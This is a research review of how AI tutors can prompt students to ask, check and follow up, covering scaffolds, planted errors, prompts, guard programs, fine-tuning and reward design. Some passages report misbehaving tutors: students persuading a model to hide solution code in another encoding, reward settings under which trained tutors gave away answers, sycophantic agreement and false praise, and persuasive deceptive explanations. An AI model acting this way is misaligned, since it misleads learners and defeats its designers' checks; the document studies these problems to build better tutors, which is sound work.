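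Question stems like King's leave more to the student because they give only the form of the question. Children may well need that help. In a study by Humphries and Ness, cited by Alaimi and colleagues, 93% of the questions that fifth graders asked about a text without help were low-level. In the Kids Ask experiment, one group got only question starters, which are very like stems, and did worse than the group that also got answers to work back from. Every group had starters, so the experiment can't show how much they helped, but it suggests that wording is only part of the difficulty for nine-year-olds. Older students who know more about a topic may find gaps by themselves once they have a stem.

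A stricter design has the tutor refuse a vague prompt until the student makes it more precise.

### What students ask without help

A scaffold has to improve on what students already do, and they already ask chatbots many questions. In *Asking generative artificial intelligence the right questions improves writing performance*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2025) had learners do a writing task with help from either generative AI or an online human tutor. Those with AI asked significantly more questions, usually one at a time and directly about concepts and procedures. Those with a human tutor had longer exchanges and tended to ask for feedback indirectly.

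One suggested explanation is that people are less hesitant to admit to a machine that they don't know something, which fits the expectation that a chatbot removes some of the fear of looking ignorant. Asking a chatbot may also just be quicker, since a conversation with a person involves politeness and finding out what they already know. Although people asked the chatbot more questions, they did not follow up more.

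Cheng and colleagues found that learners who asked more direct questions also wrote better texts. The researchers measured performance while learners had help, so the result doesn't show that these learners could write better afterwards. They also didn't assign learners to ask direct questions, so those who did may have differed in other ways.

In school subjects, what students ask depends heavily on the task. *What the submission does not show* (2026) sorted students' prompts from three maths tasks. About 43% were requests to explain a term, 28% were questions about whether the student's own idea was correct, and 26% were requests to solve the problem. The last figure understates how much students relied on the model, because 70% of the chats included a request to solve the problem. Of the 15 students who did all three tasks, ten changed the kind of prompt they used most between tasks.

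In *Analysis of Types of Inquiries in Student-AI Interaction*, Amoozadeh and Alipour (2026) classified 830 interactions from a university programming course into 18 types of question. A few types made up most of the total, and the mix changed substantially as students got further into the problem. So if a class asks different questions after a new scaffold is introduced, the assignment may be the cause. A fair test needs to compare the same task with and without the scaffold.

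Follow-up questions are scarce in programming too. *Design and Deployment of a Course-Aware AI Tutor* (2026) counted 17 simple follow-up questions in an introductory Python course and 47 requests for code, even though the developers had tried to keep the tutor from giving full solutions. In the three computing courses in *Investigating Student Interaction Patterns with Large Language Model-Powered Course Assistants*, about 31% of conversations ended after a single exchange. In another 21%, the student opened the assistant and left without typing anything.

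A Socratic tutor doesn't necessarily get students to ask better questions. Hashmi and Rebello (2026), in *A bottom-up taxonomy of student discourse with a Socratic AI physics tutor*, sorted what students in a mechanics course typed to such a tutor into 357 categories. About half of what they said fell into 25 of these. The most common turns dealt with equations or with how to proceed. In many of the turns about how to proceed, students left the strategy to the tutor, and a question like "What do I do next?" also leaves the tutor to decide what is worth asking.

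### Deciding which questions are better

All of this depends on being able to tell better questions from worse ones. Researchers have several scales for rating questions, but the scales disagree.

Different measures of question quality can disagree. Abdelghani and colleagues use "What is the difference between vaccines and medication?" from Kids Ask to illustrate the kind of question they want from children, because the answer isn't in the text. *Can theory-driven learning analytics dashboard enhance human-AI collaboration in writing learning?* (2025) uses a scale that would rate this question as shallow, because it rates all comparisons that way. The same scale lists "How to use past tense in abstract" as deep. A divergent question, meaning one the text doesn't answer, can also be trivial. Alaimi and colleagues count "How many different kinds of Nobel prizes are there?" as divergent because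 the article didn't give the number.

Abdelghani and colleagues also gave each question a quality score from 2 to 8. Only one point depends on whether the answer requires an explanation, and the rest are for grammar and the use of a question word. "Why are dinosaurs big?" gets 8 points, while "How big were the dinosaurs?" and the clumsy "Why the dinosaurs are big?" both get 7. The group with answer cues scored higher, which could mean that its questions were deeper, better formed or both.

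Scales designed for human tutoring can also overstate the depth of students' questions to chatbots. Graesser and Person counted "how" questions as deep because a student who asked one was usually trying to follow the reasoning. *How Do I ...?* (2026) found that such procedural questions predominate in students' conversations with chatbots, but that they include messages such as "im not sure can you just tell me". A classifier that follows the old scale would count a student's request for the chatbot to do the work as a deep question.

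The computing courses show the same pattern on a different scale. *Investigating Student Interaction Patterns with Large Language Model-Powered Course Assistants* rated beginners' questions higher than those of students in the most advanced course. The beginners' questions mostly involved applying, analysing and evaluating, while the advanced students more often asked for facts and explanations. The researchers suspect that beginners expected more from the assistant because they relied on it more. If so, a high rating shows how demanding the request was for the model but is weak evidence of how hard the student had thought.

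These weaknesses matter more when the score goes to the student. Ask.SMILE, a tool that runs on OpenAI's models, rates each question from level 1 (recalling a fact) to level 5 (evaluating or creating) and suggests how to improve it, but doesn't answer it. Phan, Yukhymenko-Lescroart and Bonk (2026), in *AI and critical thinking*, surveyed 178 trainee teachers who each had to write at least 50 questions with it for a course.

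The score motivated the students. Three quarters said they had become competitive about reaching higher levels, and two thirds had asked more hypothetical questions to reach level 5. About 71% had reworded the same question each time, and 15% had tried it in different languages. Only 30% said they had really wanted to know the answer and hadn't much cared about the level. More than a quarter had trouble thinking of questions.

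Phan and colleagues take the rewording as a sign that the trainees were exploring and refining their questions. Some surely were, and learning to tell a level 2 question from a level 4 one is useful for a future teacher. But trainees can also use "What would happen if …?" as a formula for getting a 5. The survey had no comparison group and counted towards the course grade, so it can't show whether the trainees' questions improved. A fairer test would have trainees write questions on a new topic without a score, and have people who don't know which trainees used the tool judge the results.

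## How can a model get students to check its answers and follow up?

Most students rarely check a chatbot's answers or ask follow-up questions when they use it on their own. Researchers have tried teaching students to do both and building reminders into the model.

### What students do without help

*The Illusion of Understanding* (Abdelghani, Murayama and colleagues, 2026), the revised version of their 2025 middle school study with ChatGPT, gives the most detailed record of how students behave unaided. In the study, 63 French students aged 14 and 15 worked on six science problems and could ask ChatGPT as many questions as they liked. Each problem came with a suggested prompt that was either precise or vague. The students rated their confidence in what they already knew, in the suggested prompt and in every reply.

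The students could barely tell good prompts from poor ones, or good ChatGPT answers from poor ones. The researchers measured this with d′, which compares how often a student approves good items with how often the student approves poor ones, and is zero for someone who can't tell them apart. The average was 0.19 for prompts and 0.07 for answers, and neither differed reliably from zero. Students rated 76% of the good answers and 71% of the poor ones as useful. These percentages count the middle rating on a three-point scale as approval, although that rating described the answer as general or incomplete. A student who gave a vague answer that rating had arguably judged it correctly, so the 71% probably overstates how often students were fooled.

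The shortage of follow-up questions is harder to dispute. The students sent ChatGPT 400 questions over 378 attempts at a problem, and only 22 of those questions, from 14 students, were follow-ups. All the students had to rate every reply, so asking for a rating evidently doesn't get many students to follow up.

Students explained more of the problems correctly if they had received more good answers, could tell good answers from poor ones, and followed up after poor ones. These are correlations, and the one with follow-up questions is based on at most 14 students. Students who were enthusiastic about AI or confident in their prior knowledge were worse at judging answers.

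Students' own prompts led to good answers 39% of the time, compared with 84% for the precise suggestions. A scaffold that gets students to write their own questions can therefore leave them with worse answers, unless they also notice when an answer is poor and ask again.

### A workshop for the students

Clerc and colleagues used the same kind of task to test whether teaching could help. Of their 116 students, 76 had attended a two-hour workshop two days earlier. It covered how language models generate text and why a fluent answer can be wrong. The students discussed common faults in answers as a class, then worked in small groups on topics unrelated to the later science problems. Each group received a goal and a prompt, predicted whether the prompt would produce a good answer, tried it, judged the result, and revised the prompt if necessary.

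After accepting a prompt that left out necessary information, workshop students asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% in the control group. They also accepted fewer of these prompts (51.5% against 66.7%) and judged the model's answers more accurately. Their final explanations averaged 11.4 out of 20, against 10.3 in the control group.

Follow-up questions were associated with better explanations only in the workshop group, where the difference was about five points. Control students also scored lower when they replaced a good prompt with one of their own, while workshop students did not. Knowing what is missing from an answer may therefore matter more than simply asking again.

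Classes attended the workshop according to their timetables, so the groups may have differed in ways the researchers didn't measure, such as ability in science. Another 27 students attended but missed the test. If they were less conscientious than their classmates, their absence made the workshop look more effective than it was. Clerc and colleagues also cite contrary evidence from Puppart and Aru (2025), who found that a short course in AI literacy did not reduce over-reliance on incorrect recommendations from ChatGPT.

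Because the workshop changed the students rather than the model, they can use the habit with any chatbot, including one with no teaching instructions. But for the same reason, the results aren't evidence that a tutoring model could produce the same habit by adding a sentence to its replies.

### Asking for a prediction or a confidence rating

The simplest built-in design has the model ask for the student's guess before answering, so the student has something of their own to compare with the answer. When a student types "why does ice float?", the model replies, "What's your guess, and how sure are you from 1 to 5?" The student writes "because it's lighter, 4". The model then gives its explanation and adds, "A big block of ice is heavier than a cup of water, and it still floats. What would you change in your guess?"

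Most of the evidence concerns what students learn. In experiments by Giebl and colleagues, people who tried to answer a question before searching Google later remembered more of what they found. The benefit was largest for people who already knew something about the topic. Akgun and Toker (2025), in *Struggle First, Prompt Later*, tested the same idea with ChatGPT. In their first experiment, 61 students in a statistics course faced a cybersecurity problem that required a method they had not yet learned. Half tried it alone before using ChatGPT, and the other half could use ChatGPT immediately. From three experiments, they conclude that trying a problem before using ChatGPT improves learning, especially on open-ended tasks that call for judgement. Because the experiments tested what students had learned, they don't show whether the students examined ChatGPT's answers more carefully.

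Making a prediction could even make a student less likely to check the model's answer. People tend to accept answers they expected, so a student who guesses wrong and gets the same wrong answer from the model has little reason to look further.

Confidence ratings have weaker support. Students in both French studies rated their confidence before every problem, and those without the workshop still rarely followed up. Neither study had a group that skipped the ratings, so the ratings may have helped a little. They would probably help more if the model used them, for instance by returning to a wrong guess that the student had been sure of.

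There is better evidence for telling students how they have been using the model. In *Designing Against Deskilling*, Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) had 704 people practise fractions online with an assistant that gave guidance by default and complete answers on request. Between exercises, some participants saw a message that described how much help they had requested and what that meant for their skills, and asked them to think about their own understanding. The message roughly halved the odds that they would request a complete answer (odds ratio 0.47) and improved their results on a later test without AI (odds ratio 1.51). Others could earn ten points for a correct answer without much help but only one after requesting the full solution, and this had no detectable effect. The experiment shows that a message from the software can change how people monitor themselves, but it provides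 little evidence about spotting errors, because it dealt with how much help people request, and people can over-use correct answers too.

### Stating uncertainty

A model can also tell the student which part of an answer to check. After explaining that water expands by about 9% when it freezes, it might add, "I'm sure that ice is less dense than water. I'm less sure that the 9% figure holds for very cold ice, so it's worth looking up if you need it." A careful student would then search for the density of ice at −50 °C, or ask whether ice shrinks as it gets colder.

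*Is That Clear?* (2026) cites research in which people relied less on a language model's answers when the model expressed uncertainty in the first person. That helps only when the answer is wrong. *Engaging with AI* (2025), a study of high-stakes decisions, reports a result closer to what a tutor needs. Showing people how confident the AI was helped them follow it when it was right and rely on it less when it was wrong, although they still tended to follow wrong advice.

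The signal therefore has to track the model's actual errors. A permanent notice that "AI can make mistakes" gives the student no reason to check one sentence rather than another. Unjustified certainty also does harm, because people trust and rely on a system more when it expresses confidence, according to earlier research reported in *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026).

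None of these studies counted students' questions. An uncertain answer might lead a student to ask more, or to switch to a source that sounds more certain.

### Asking for a flaw or a source

Here the model explains why ice floats, then says, "One sentence in my answer states something without explaining it. Which one?" The student picks the sentence about molecules locking into an open pattern and asks why they do that. The student had to reread the answer to respond to the model's question, and this led them to ask a question of their own.

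Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023) ran the best-known experiment on questions of this type in *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me*. Their 204 participants judged whether socially divisive statements were logically valid. One statement, reproduced in Microsoft's design guidance page *AI-framed questioning*, argues that government action cannot bring about equality of opportunity because a British equality bill of 2010 ended in repeal. The AI system asked some participants whether the failure of one bill means that other government actions would fail too. It explained its verdict to others, and the rest got no feedback.

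In MIT Media Lab's *AI Systems that Use Questioning to Improve Critical Thinking*, participants who got questions were significantly better at recognising flawed statements than either of the other groups. The questions also increased people's need for more information before deciding, which is a step towards following up.

The result applies only partly to tutoring. The system in the experiment was always correct and aimed its questions directly at the flaw. A tutoring model that could find the flaw in its own answer could have corrected it, so Danry's method is better suited to claims in material the student brings, such as a newspaper article or a draft essay. The participants also answered questions rather than asking them, and the experiment did not test whether they could later come up with such questions themselves.

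Later work has been smaller or less conclusive. *Engaging with AI* also tried reflective questions, which prompted people to think more critically about the AI's suggestions, but the paper warns that the extra mental effort can lead to overthinking and to rejecting good advice. *Iffy-Or-Not* (2025) tested a browser extension that flags fallacies in online comments and suggests searches. Its 18 users became more attentive to what they read and also more cynical. Cynicism is a poor result for a tutor, because doubting everything doesn't help a student decide what to check.

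Asking for a source leads the student to look outside the conversation. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes research in which explanations made people trust both correct and incorrect suggestions more, while clickable sources encouraged them to accept mainly the correct ones. But *Is That Clear?* cites a finding that explanations and sources can make people less willing to ask follow-up questions. This may be because a reply with links looks complete.

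In *Enhancing Critical Thinking in Generative AI Search with Metacognitive Prompts*, Singh, Guan and Rieh (2025) combined the two requests. Forty university students researched how AI affects education with the AI search tool Perplexity. The researchers showed half of them occasional messages beside their notes. In one message, they asked whether there was anything the students did not fully understand and, if so, told them to explore the sources or ask follow-up questions. In another, they asked how closely a reply matched the students' expectations.

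Of the students who received messages, 80% pursued an idea through follow-up questions, compared with 50% of the others. They also covered more topics, an average of 4.9 against 2.6. More of them looked into the sources (75% against 60%), but that difference could easily be chance in a group of 40. The follow-up result only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.047), and the researchers tested several other outcomes.

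This is still the most direct evidence that messages during a conversation can get students to ask more, because the researchers counted the students' own questions. But a person chose when to send the messages by watching each student's screen for pauses and one-sided searches. Software would have to choose the timing from clicks and typing. Some students ignored messages that arrived while they were writing, and one responded to a request for a summary by asking Perplexity to summarise the topic.

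Students who find a flaw may want to confront the model with it, but the model's reply is an unreliable check. *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026) notes that a model may repeat the error or apologise and agree with the student. An apology looks like a correction even when the model is only agreeing with the student. A tutor that asks students to challenge its answers therefore has to keep its answer when it was right, and should send them to outside evidence, such as a textbook or the half-full bottle in the freezer.

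### Offering a counter-argument

The model can supply an objection instead of asking students to find one. In a lesson on floating ice, it might say, "Someone in your class says this must be wrong, because solids are denser than liquids and ought to sink. What would you tell them?" To reply, the student has to check whether the general rule holds for water. A good answer might be another question, such as "Is water the only one that does this?"

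In research on AI-assisted decisions, a counter-explanation is a reason why the AI might be wrong. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier studies in which counter-explanations reduced over-reliance more than the usual supporting explanations did. It also proposes showing them only when a user's trust is high, because constant objections could make people reject good advice. A tutor could apply the same rule by giving a counter-explanation when a student accepts three answers in a row without comment.

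Singh and colleagues left students to find the objections themselves. When a student's searches had become one-sided, the system sent the message "What perspectives might you be missing from your current understanding?" Students rated this the most helpful of the five types of message. Several noticed that Perplexity had given them only the benefits of AI in education, so they asked about the drawbacks. One student would have preferred the system to name the missing perspectives.

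That preference may be right for beginners, who can't list perspectives they have never encountered. But students who are always given counter-arguments get no practice in thinking of their own. A tutor could supply the first counter-argument and ask the student for the next.

### Playing a confused learner

In the remaining design, the model plays a student who has misunderstood. It might ask, "So ice floats because it's cold, and cold things rise?" The real student replies that cold has nothing to do with it and that ice takes up more room. The model then asks, "But if it takes up more room, isn't there more of it to sink?" Now the real student has to separate volume from weight, which they didn't have to do in their first explanation.

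Researchers call such a character a teachable agent, and the idea long predates language models. *Chrysalis* (2025) traces it to a 1991 program that taught calculus. In the better-known Betty's Brain, students teach a character by drawing a map of how concepts connect. Checking the character's answers is part of the student's role because students expect a learner to make mistakes, and even those who would never question ChatGPT may willingly correct a confused beginner.

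Shahriar and Matsuda (2024), in *I am confused! How to differentiate between…?*, worked with SimStudent, a teachable agent for algebra. SimStudent tries a step in solving an equation, and the student approves or rejects it. After a rejection, it asks why it was wrong. The researchers added follow-up questions written by GPT-3.5 in three stages:

1. One copy of the model writes the explanation that a good teacher would give.
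2. Another compares it with what the student has said so far.
3. If something is missing, a third asks about it in the voice of a puzzled learner, as in "How can we differentiate between the coefficient and the constant in an equation?"

The study compared 42 middle school students in three groups, whose agent asked no follow-up questions, a fixed request to explain more, or tailored questions. Students who got follow-up questions improved reliably between a test before the sessions and one after them, while students who got none did not. Tailored questions led to no higher scores than the fixed request, but students who got them taught the agent far fewer problems in a similar amount of time, an average of 27 instead of 61.

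Only nine students got the tailored questions, and the researchers recruited them later, for a separate study. The difference in problems taught could therefore be due to differences between the students. The equal scores are more useful to a designer, because a stock question like "Can you explain that more?" takes almost no work to build.

Language models have trouble playing beginners because they already know the subject. *Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that if a simulated beginner seems too competent, learners may stop explaining and checking and just accept its answers. SimStudent avoided this by keeping its knowledge of algebra in a separate set of rules, which it learned from the student, and using the language model only to generate questions.

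Results from a whole course are mixed. In *Learning by Teaching* (2025), computing students taught a language model in four assignments. They did better than earlier cohorts on assignments and projects, but not reliably on exams. Comparing cohorts can't separate the effect of the teaching exercise from that of other changes between years, including the other AI tools available to students.

All of these studies measured how well students learned the subject. Correcting a character that is supposed to be wrong may be good practice for correcting one that is supposed to be right, but none of the studies tested this.

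### Planting errors on purpose

Students can't practise catching errors if the model hardly makes any. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), human tutors reviewed 3,617 messages drafted by Google's LearnLM and found factual errors in five, about one in 700. Error rates vary with the task and with what counts as an error. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025) counted anything that might confuse a student, and found errors in 7% of 2,389 pieces of feedback on a statistics exam. At either rate, a student who checks everything will mostly confirm correct answers and may well stop checking.

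In *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose*, Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026) therefore added errors deliberately. In an introductory programming course in Auckland, 917 students described a program in words and a model wrote the code. Whenever the code passed hidden tests, the software prompted the model for five slightly broken versions and showed the student the first one that ran but failed the tests. A typical bug counted each negative number twice. The instructions had warned students that the model was likely to make mistakes and told them to read the code carefully.

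Students edited the code themselves 68% of the time when the first faulty code in a session contained a planted bug, compared with 45% when the fault came from the model or the student's own description. They also fixed planted bugs on the next attempt more often (90% against 51%), but these were small faults in code that had just been correct. In written comments, many students said they had practised debugging and reading code, and some said they had become more cautious about AI.

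Students knew from the failed tests that something was wrong, so the exercise gave them practice in finding and fixing errors, but much less in suspecting them. When a chatbot explains why ice floats, students don't have a failed test to go by. The study also had no control group and did not measure learning or trust.

Hidden errors are riskier because a student who misses one learns something untrue, and students do miss subtle errors, particularly in subjects they don't know well. In *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (2026), when a child's instructions for a chatbot were too vague, the software rewrote some of the chatbot's replies to be fluent but false. The children could not switch this off, and nothing on the screen revealed it.

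An invented justification can make a wrong answer more convincing. *Deceptive explanations by large language models lead people to change their beliefs* (2025) describes an experiment with 589 people in which false explanations written by AI were more persuasive than honest ones. According to MIT Media Lab, people who were confident in their own knowledge were sometimes misled more.

Deliberate mistakes can also reduce students' trust in the tutor. *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (2026) cites a 2003 experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues in which people quickly lost trust in an automated aid after seeing it make a mistake, and regained some of it when they learned why such mistakes happen. A student who discovers that a tutor was wrong on purpose has more reason for distrust than those people did, and may start to doubt the tutor's other answers, even though nearly all of them are correct.

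Planted errors are worth using in a separate exercise where students know there are errors, have a way to check each answer, and get a full correction at the end. In ordinary tutoring, the harm outweighs the benefit, because students bring questions they can't answer themselves and will struggle to notice when the tutor misleads them.

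## How are these behaviours built into a model and its interface?

Language models normally answer the questions they receive, so every scaffold described so far needs extra instructions, software or training to make the model respond differently.

### Why models answer by default

*The Assistance Dilemma* (Macina, Kapur and Sachan, 2026) traces models' habit of answering directly to both main stages of training. In the first stage, a model learns from text in which answers usually follow questions directly. In the second, developers collect ratings of possible replies and train the model to produce the kind that scores well. The ratings usually cover one reply at a time, so a question that would help the student four messages later seems unhelpful. According to Edutopia's *Putting ChatGPT's Study Mode Through Its Paces* (2026), the team behind ChatGPT accepts that students can use the standard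 version as an "answer machine".

*LLM Pedagogical Behavior in AI Tutoring Interactions* shows that a model given no tutoring instructions may rarely prompt students to think for themselves. It covers 14,637 replies from GPT-4o-mini to 203 students on a university AI course in 2024 and 2025. The system prompt was just "You are a helpful assistant". About 55% of the replies gave a complete solution and 40% explained how to reach one. Only 2.0% prompted the student to reason or try something, and 0.3% gave a hint. The software that sorted the replies mislabelled solutions as explanations more often than the reverse, so the true share of solutions is probably higher. The study covered only one small, now old model, and most of the requests concerned programming assignments.

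In the same data, 41% of the messages students wrote next after an explanation were conceptual questions. After a prompt to reason, only 10% were, and students most often supplied more context. The comparison includes just 288 prompting replies, and because it is observational, the students who received them may have wanted something different to begin with. But the result fits Wood's point that children say less when teachers question them more.

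When models ask users questions, the purpose is often practical. *What Makes a Question Curious?* examined four collections of conversations, including one in which people wrote the assistant's side. Between 17% and 28% of the assistants' questions were curious, meaning they asked about reasons, assumptions or alternatives. Many of the others were questions like "What format should I use?" or "Would you like me to continue?" These percentages don't show how often models ask questions at all. Curious questions also didn't reliably lead users to ask questions in return. Compared with other questions, they made users slightly more likely to ask something in the next message in one collection and less likely in another, although users' replies were longer and more exploratory in both.

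### Writing a system prompt

The cheapest way to change this behaviour is to describe a better one in the system prompt. A short prompt for the lesson on ice might be:

> You are a science tutor for 14-year-olds. When the student asks something, ask for their best guess first. Then explain part of the answer in three sentences or fewer, mention one surprising fact that your explanation doesn't cover, and invite the student to ask about it. After each explanation, suggest one way to check it without you. If the student gets stuck twice on the same point, explain it in full.

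These instructions cover asking, checking and following up, and include an alternative for the student who types "idk". Current models follow such instructions well over a few messages. Macina, Kapur and Sachan tested models at 100 points taken from real tutoring sessions, using the TutorMoments benchmark, which scores replies from 0 to 1. With a plain prompt, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.48 for rigour, which includes pushing students to justify their reasoning, and 0.67 for avoiding too much help. With a prompt that spelled out the benchmark's criteria, its scores rose to 0.92 and 0.97.

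The prompt is harder to follow in a long chat. Suppose a student moves from ice to icebergs to a homework sheet, then writes in the twentieth message, "pls just tell me, test tomorrow". The prompt doesn't specify whether that counts as being stuck, and the model has no counter for "twice", so it has to count from the transcript each time. If it gives the full answer, that answer becomes part of the text it continues from. The next request then follows an example of the tutor simply answering, while the instructions are twenty messages back. Macina and colleagues cite research in which models in long conversations adjusted too much to the latest messages. Even a model that obeys the prompt will have invited the student to ask about a surprising fact up to twenty times, because the prompt doesn't include an instruction to stop as the student improves.

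Pisan (2026), in *Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer*, considers a single prompt necessary but insufficient. The prompt has to make the model warm, Socratic, accurate and unwilling to reveal solutions, and these aims conflict when a frustrated student pushes. OpenAI accepted a similar weakness when it built ChatGPT's study mode with system instructions. According to *Introducing study mode* (OpenAI, 2025), this approach let the company learn quickly from student feedback but led to some inconsistent behaviour and mistakes across conversations. OpenAI planned to train the behaviour into its main models later.

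### Putting a program around the model

Developers can also leave the wording to the model and let an ordinary program make the teaching decisions. A simple version is a state machine, which has a fixed set of stages and rules for moving between them. *AutoTutor meets Large Language Models* (2024) describes one for maths word problems. At each step of the solution, the tutor first asks for the calculation ("Can you calculate the total cost incurred?"). If the student fails, the tutor names the numbers to add, and after a second failure it gives the answer. This is close to the 1978 rule of contingent help, because the next step starts with a vague prompt again.

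The stages can follow almost any teaching plan. In *Towards the Pedagogical Steering of Large Language Models for Tutoring*, Puech, Macina and colleagues (2024) describe a program that adjusts the prompt so that the model keeps to a plan of possible moves. They used it for productive failure, in which students attempt a problem before anyone teaches them the method. In a field study with 17 high school students in Singapore, the model followed the plan.

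For question scaffolds, the most useful idea may be to hold students at a stage until they respond as required. *Hybrid LLM-Embedded Dialogue Agents for Learner Reflection* (2026) describes a program that takes learners through a fixed series of reflections on a project. A language model judges whether each free-text reply is relevant and asks for more if it isn't. The program moves on only when the learner has given the required response. A designer could require that response to be a question. Kids Ask had a stage for typing a question but accepted anything. A model could now check that the student had asked something about the wax, though some students would still type "why?" just to move on.

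Pisan built a much stricter system for two university courses on data structures. It sorts help into eight levels:

1. acknowledging the student's effort and encouraging them
2. restating the problem
3. pointing to the relevant concept or slide
4. asking a leading question about the next step
5. describing the approach in words
6. working through an example on a different problem
7. giving an outline of the code with the key lines left blank
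8. showing the full solution

Before each reply, a program sets the highest level of help the model may give. It uses stored records, such as how well the student has mastered the topic, and never reads the student's messages, so students can't raise the limit by arguing. The limit falls as mastery rises, so this is scaffolding in the strict sense. Students who share faulty code normally qualify for at least a description of the approach, because they have already tried. Only an instructor can unlock the full solution.

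The model then writes its reply within the limit. A separate program removes any solution code, including code that a student has persuaded the model to disguise in another encoding. If the reply looks risky, a second model compares it with the limit and can send it back for rewriting. The second model isn't given the student's message either, which protects it from the same persuasion.

Pisan tested the system on scripted students. One repeatedly demanded the code, and another claimed that a teaching assistant had allowed it. Pisan also included a student who was honestly stuck, because a tutor that blocks too much drives students back to a plain chatbot. After several rounds of fixes, the system met all four of its targets, including the one for not obstructing honest requests. Each fix exposed a subtler kind of excess help, such as replies that named the exact bug. The tutor reliably withheld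 excess help in these tests, but no real students took part, so whether anyone learns from it remains untested.

The method fits programming better than most subjects. Software can recognise solution code by its form, but an explanation of why ice floats is ordinary prose, and Pisan lists solutions in plain prose among the things the code detector misses. The eight levels rank what the tutor reveals. At level 4 the tutor asks a question, but no level requires the student to ask one.

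### Fine-tuning on tutoring dialogues

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on examples of the behaviour the developer wants. For a tutor, the examples are dialogues, and the model learns to predict the teacher's next message from everything before it. This changes the model itself, so the behaviour no longer depends entirely on a prompt.

MathDial, published in 2023, was an early collection of tutoring data. *MathTutorBench* (Macina, Daheim and colleagues, 2025) describes it as about 2,900 conversations in which real teachers tutored simulated students through maths word problems. The teachers' messages are labelled by purpose, such as probing the student's understanding. Because such data is expensive to collect, other developers have had language models write both sides of the conversation. SocraticLM, a maths tutor from 2024, was trained on 35,000 dialogues produced this way.

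A model can pick up the manner of a Socratic tutor without the judgement. *DICE* (2026) gives two examples of SocraticLM going wrong with simulated students. In one, it asked three more guiding questions after the student had reached the correct answer. In the other, it told a student who had made an arithmetic error, "That's correct!" *DICE* suggests this happens because the people or programs that produce training dialogues often have the solution in front of them, so the model learns to sound certain without learning how to work out whether the student is right. Consistent with this, SocraticLM scored 0.05 out of 1 on a *MathTutorBench* test of telling correct student solutions from incorrect ones, while the maths model it was built from scored 0.43.

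Google trained LearnLM, its family of tutoring models, on a mix of dialogues written by models and dialogues created by teachers, and gave the teachers' dialogues extra weight. Google also put teaching instructions into the training examples. An example might begin with an instruction to ask one question at a time, followed by a dialogue in which the tutor does so. LearnLM therefore learned to follow whatever teaching instructions it receives instead of a single style, so a school that wants direct explanations can ask for them. Pisan reports that expert raters preferred LearnLM to strong general models.

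LearnLM also did better than Llama 3.1 70B, a general model, in longer dialogues. Macina and colleagues used a scoring model to compare each model's replies with those of human teachers. In short dialogues, it rated LearnLM's reply above the teacher's 64% of the time and Llama's 63% of the time. In longer ones, LearnLM scored 66% and Llama dropped to 49%. The longer dialogues averaged only about six messages, far fewer than an evening of homework would involve.

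In principle, the LearnLM method could teach a model to get students to ask questions. Developers would need dialogues in which students ask good questions, but transcripts of ordinary tutoring are a poor source. Tutors asked most of the questions in Graesser and Person's sessions, so a model trained on such sessions would mainly learn to ask questions itself.

### Reinforcement learning with a simulated student

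Reinforcement learning doesn't need example dialogues. The model tries something, receives a score called a reward, and adjusts so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, used it to train a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, as a maths tutor. Another language model, Llama-3.1-8B, played the student. For each of 10,000 problems, the two held eight conversations, and the training favoured what the tutor had written in the better ones. The reward for a whole conversation was:

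**r = r_sol + (r_ped − 1) × λ**

- **r** is the total reward.
- **r_sol** is the share of correct answers when the simulated student tries the problem several times after the conversation. It runs from 0 to 1.
- **r_ped** is 1 if every judge accepts the tutor's teaching and 0 if any judge rejects it. The judges are copies of a third language model, which check whether the tutor gave away the solution and whether it was helpful.
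- **λ** (lambda) is the penalty for a rejected conversation, a number of zero or more that the researchers choose before training.

If the judges accept the conversation, the bracket is zero and the reward is r_sol. If they reject it, the reward is r_sol minus λ. Suppose that telling the student the answer raises r_sol to 0.7 and guiding the student raises it to 0.4, and that the judges reject telling and accept guiding. With λ at 0, telling earns more. With λ at 0.5, telling earns 0.2 and guiding still earns 0.4, so the model learns to guide. Guiding earns more whenever λ is above 0.3.

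The researchers trained versions with different penalties and tried them on 500 new problems:

| Tutor | Rise in the student's solve rate (percentage points) | Conversations in which the tutor gave away the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B before training | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| Trained, λ = 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| Trained, λ = 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% |
| Trained, λ = 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
| Trained, λ = 1.0 | 24.7 | 18.4% |
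| Trained, λ = 1.25 | 29.1 | 15.1% |
| Trained, λ = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |
| GPT-4o, prompted to tutor | 33.1 | 35.2% |
| LearnLM 2.0 Flash | 4.3 | 0.9% |

Raising λ from 0 to 1.5 cut the share of conversations with a leaked solution from about 90% to 5%, but lowered the student's success by 15 points. The results for values in between are uneven, probably because training runs vary by chance. LearnLM rarely gave a solution away, but it hardly helped this student. For comparison, Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues fine-tuned the same small model on conversations that the judges accepted. The fine-tuned model still gave away 36% of the solutions, and it got worse at solving maths problems itself.

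The first column is a weak measure of learning because the simulated student retried the same problem with the whole conversation still in view, so it could copy an answer the tutor had revealed. In 2026, Macina, Kapur and Sachan changed the test so that, after the conversation, the simulated student gets a similar but new problem and can see only its own messages. The tutor is scored on this test, but gets a penalty instead if it states anything false or hands over the solution. They called the resulting tutors EDUARDO.

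They also tested the 2025 tutor, which handed over the solution in 83% of conversations, far more than any version in the table with a penalty. This may be partly because they also counted conversations where the tutor left only a trivial step. The largest EDUARDO model handed over the solution in 9% of conversations, the same as before its training, so the new reward preserved its good behaviour rather than creating it.

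The improved test did not stop the tutor from giving away solutions. A small EDUARDO model did so in 61% of conversations when trained without the penalty and 31% when trained with it, yet the student's gain was almost identical. Because giving away the solution barely changed the gain, rewarding the gain did not discourage it. This comparison rests on one training run per version, but it suggests that a reward for learning gains alone won't produce a Socratic tutor.

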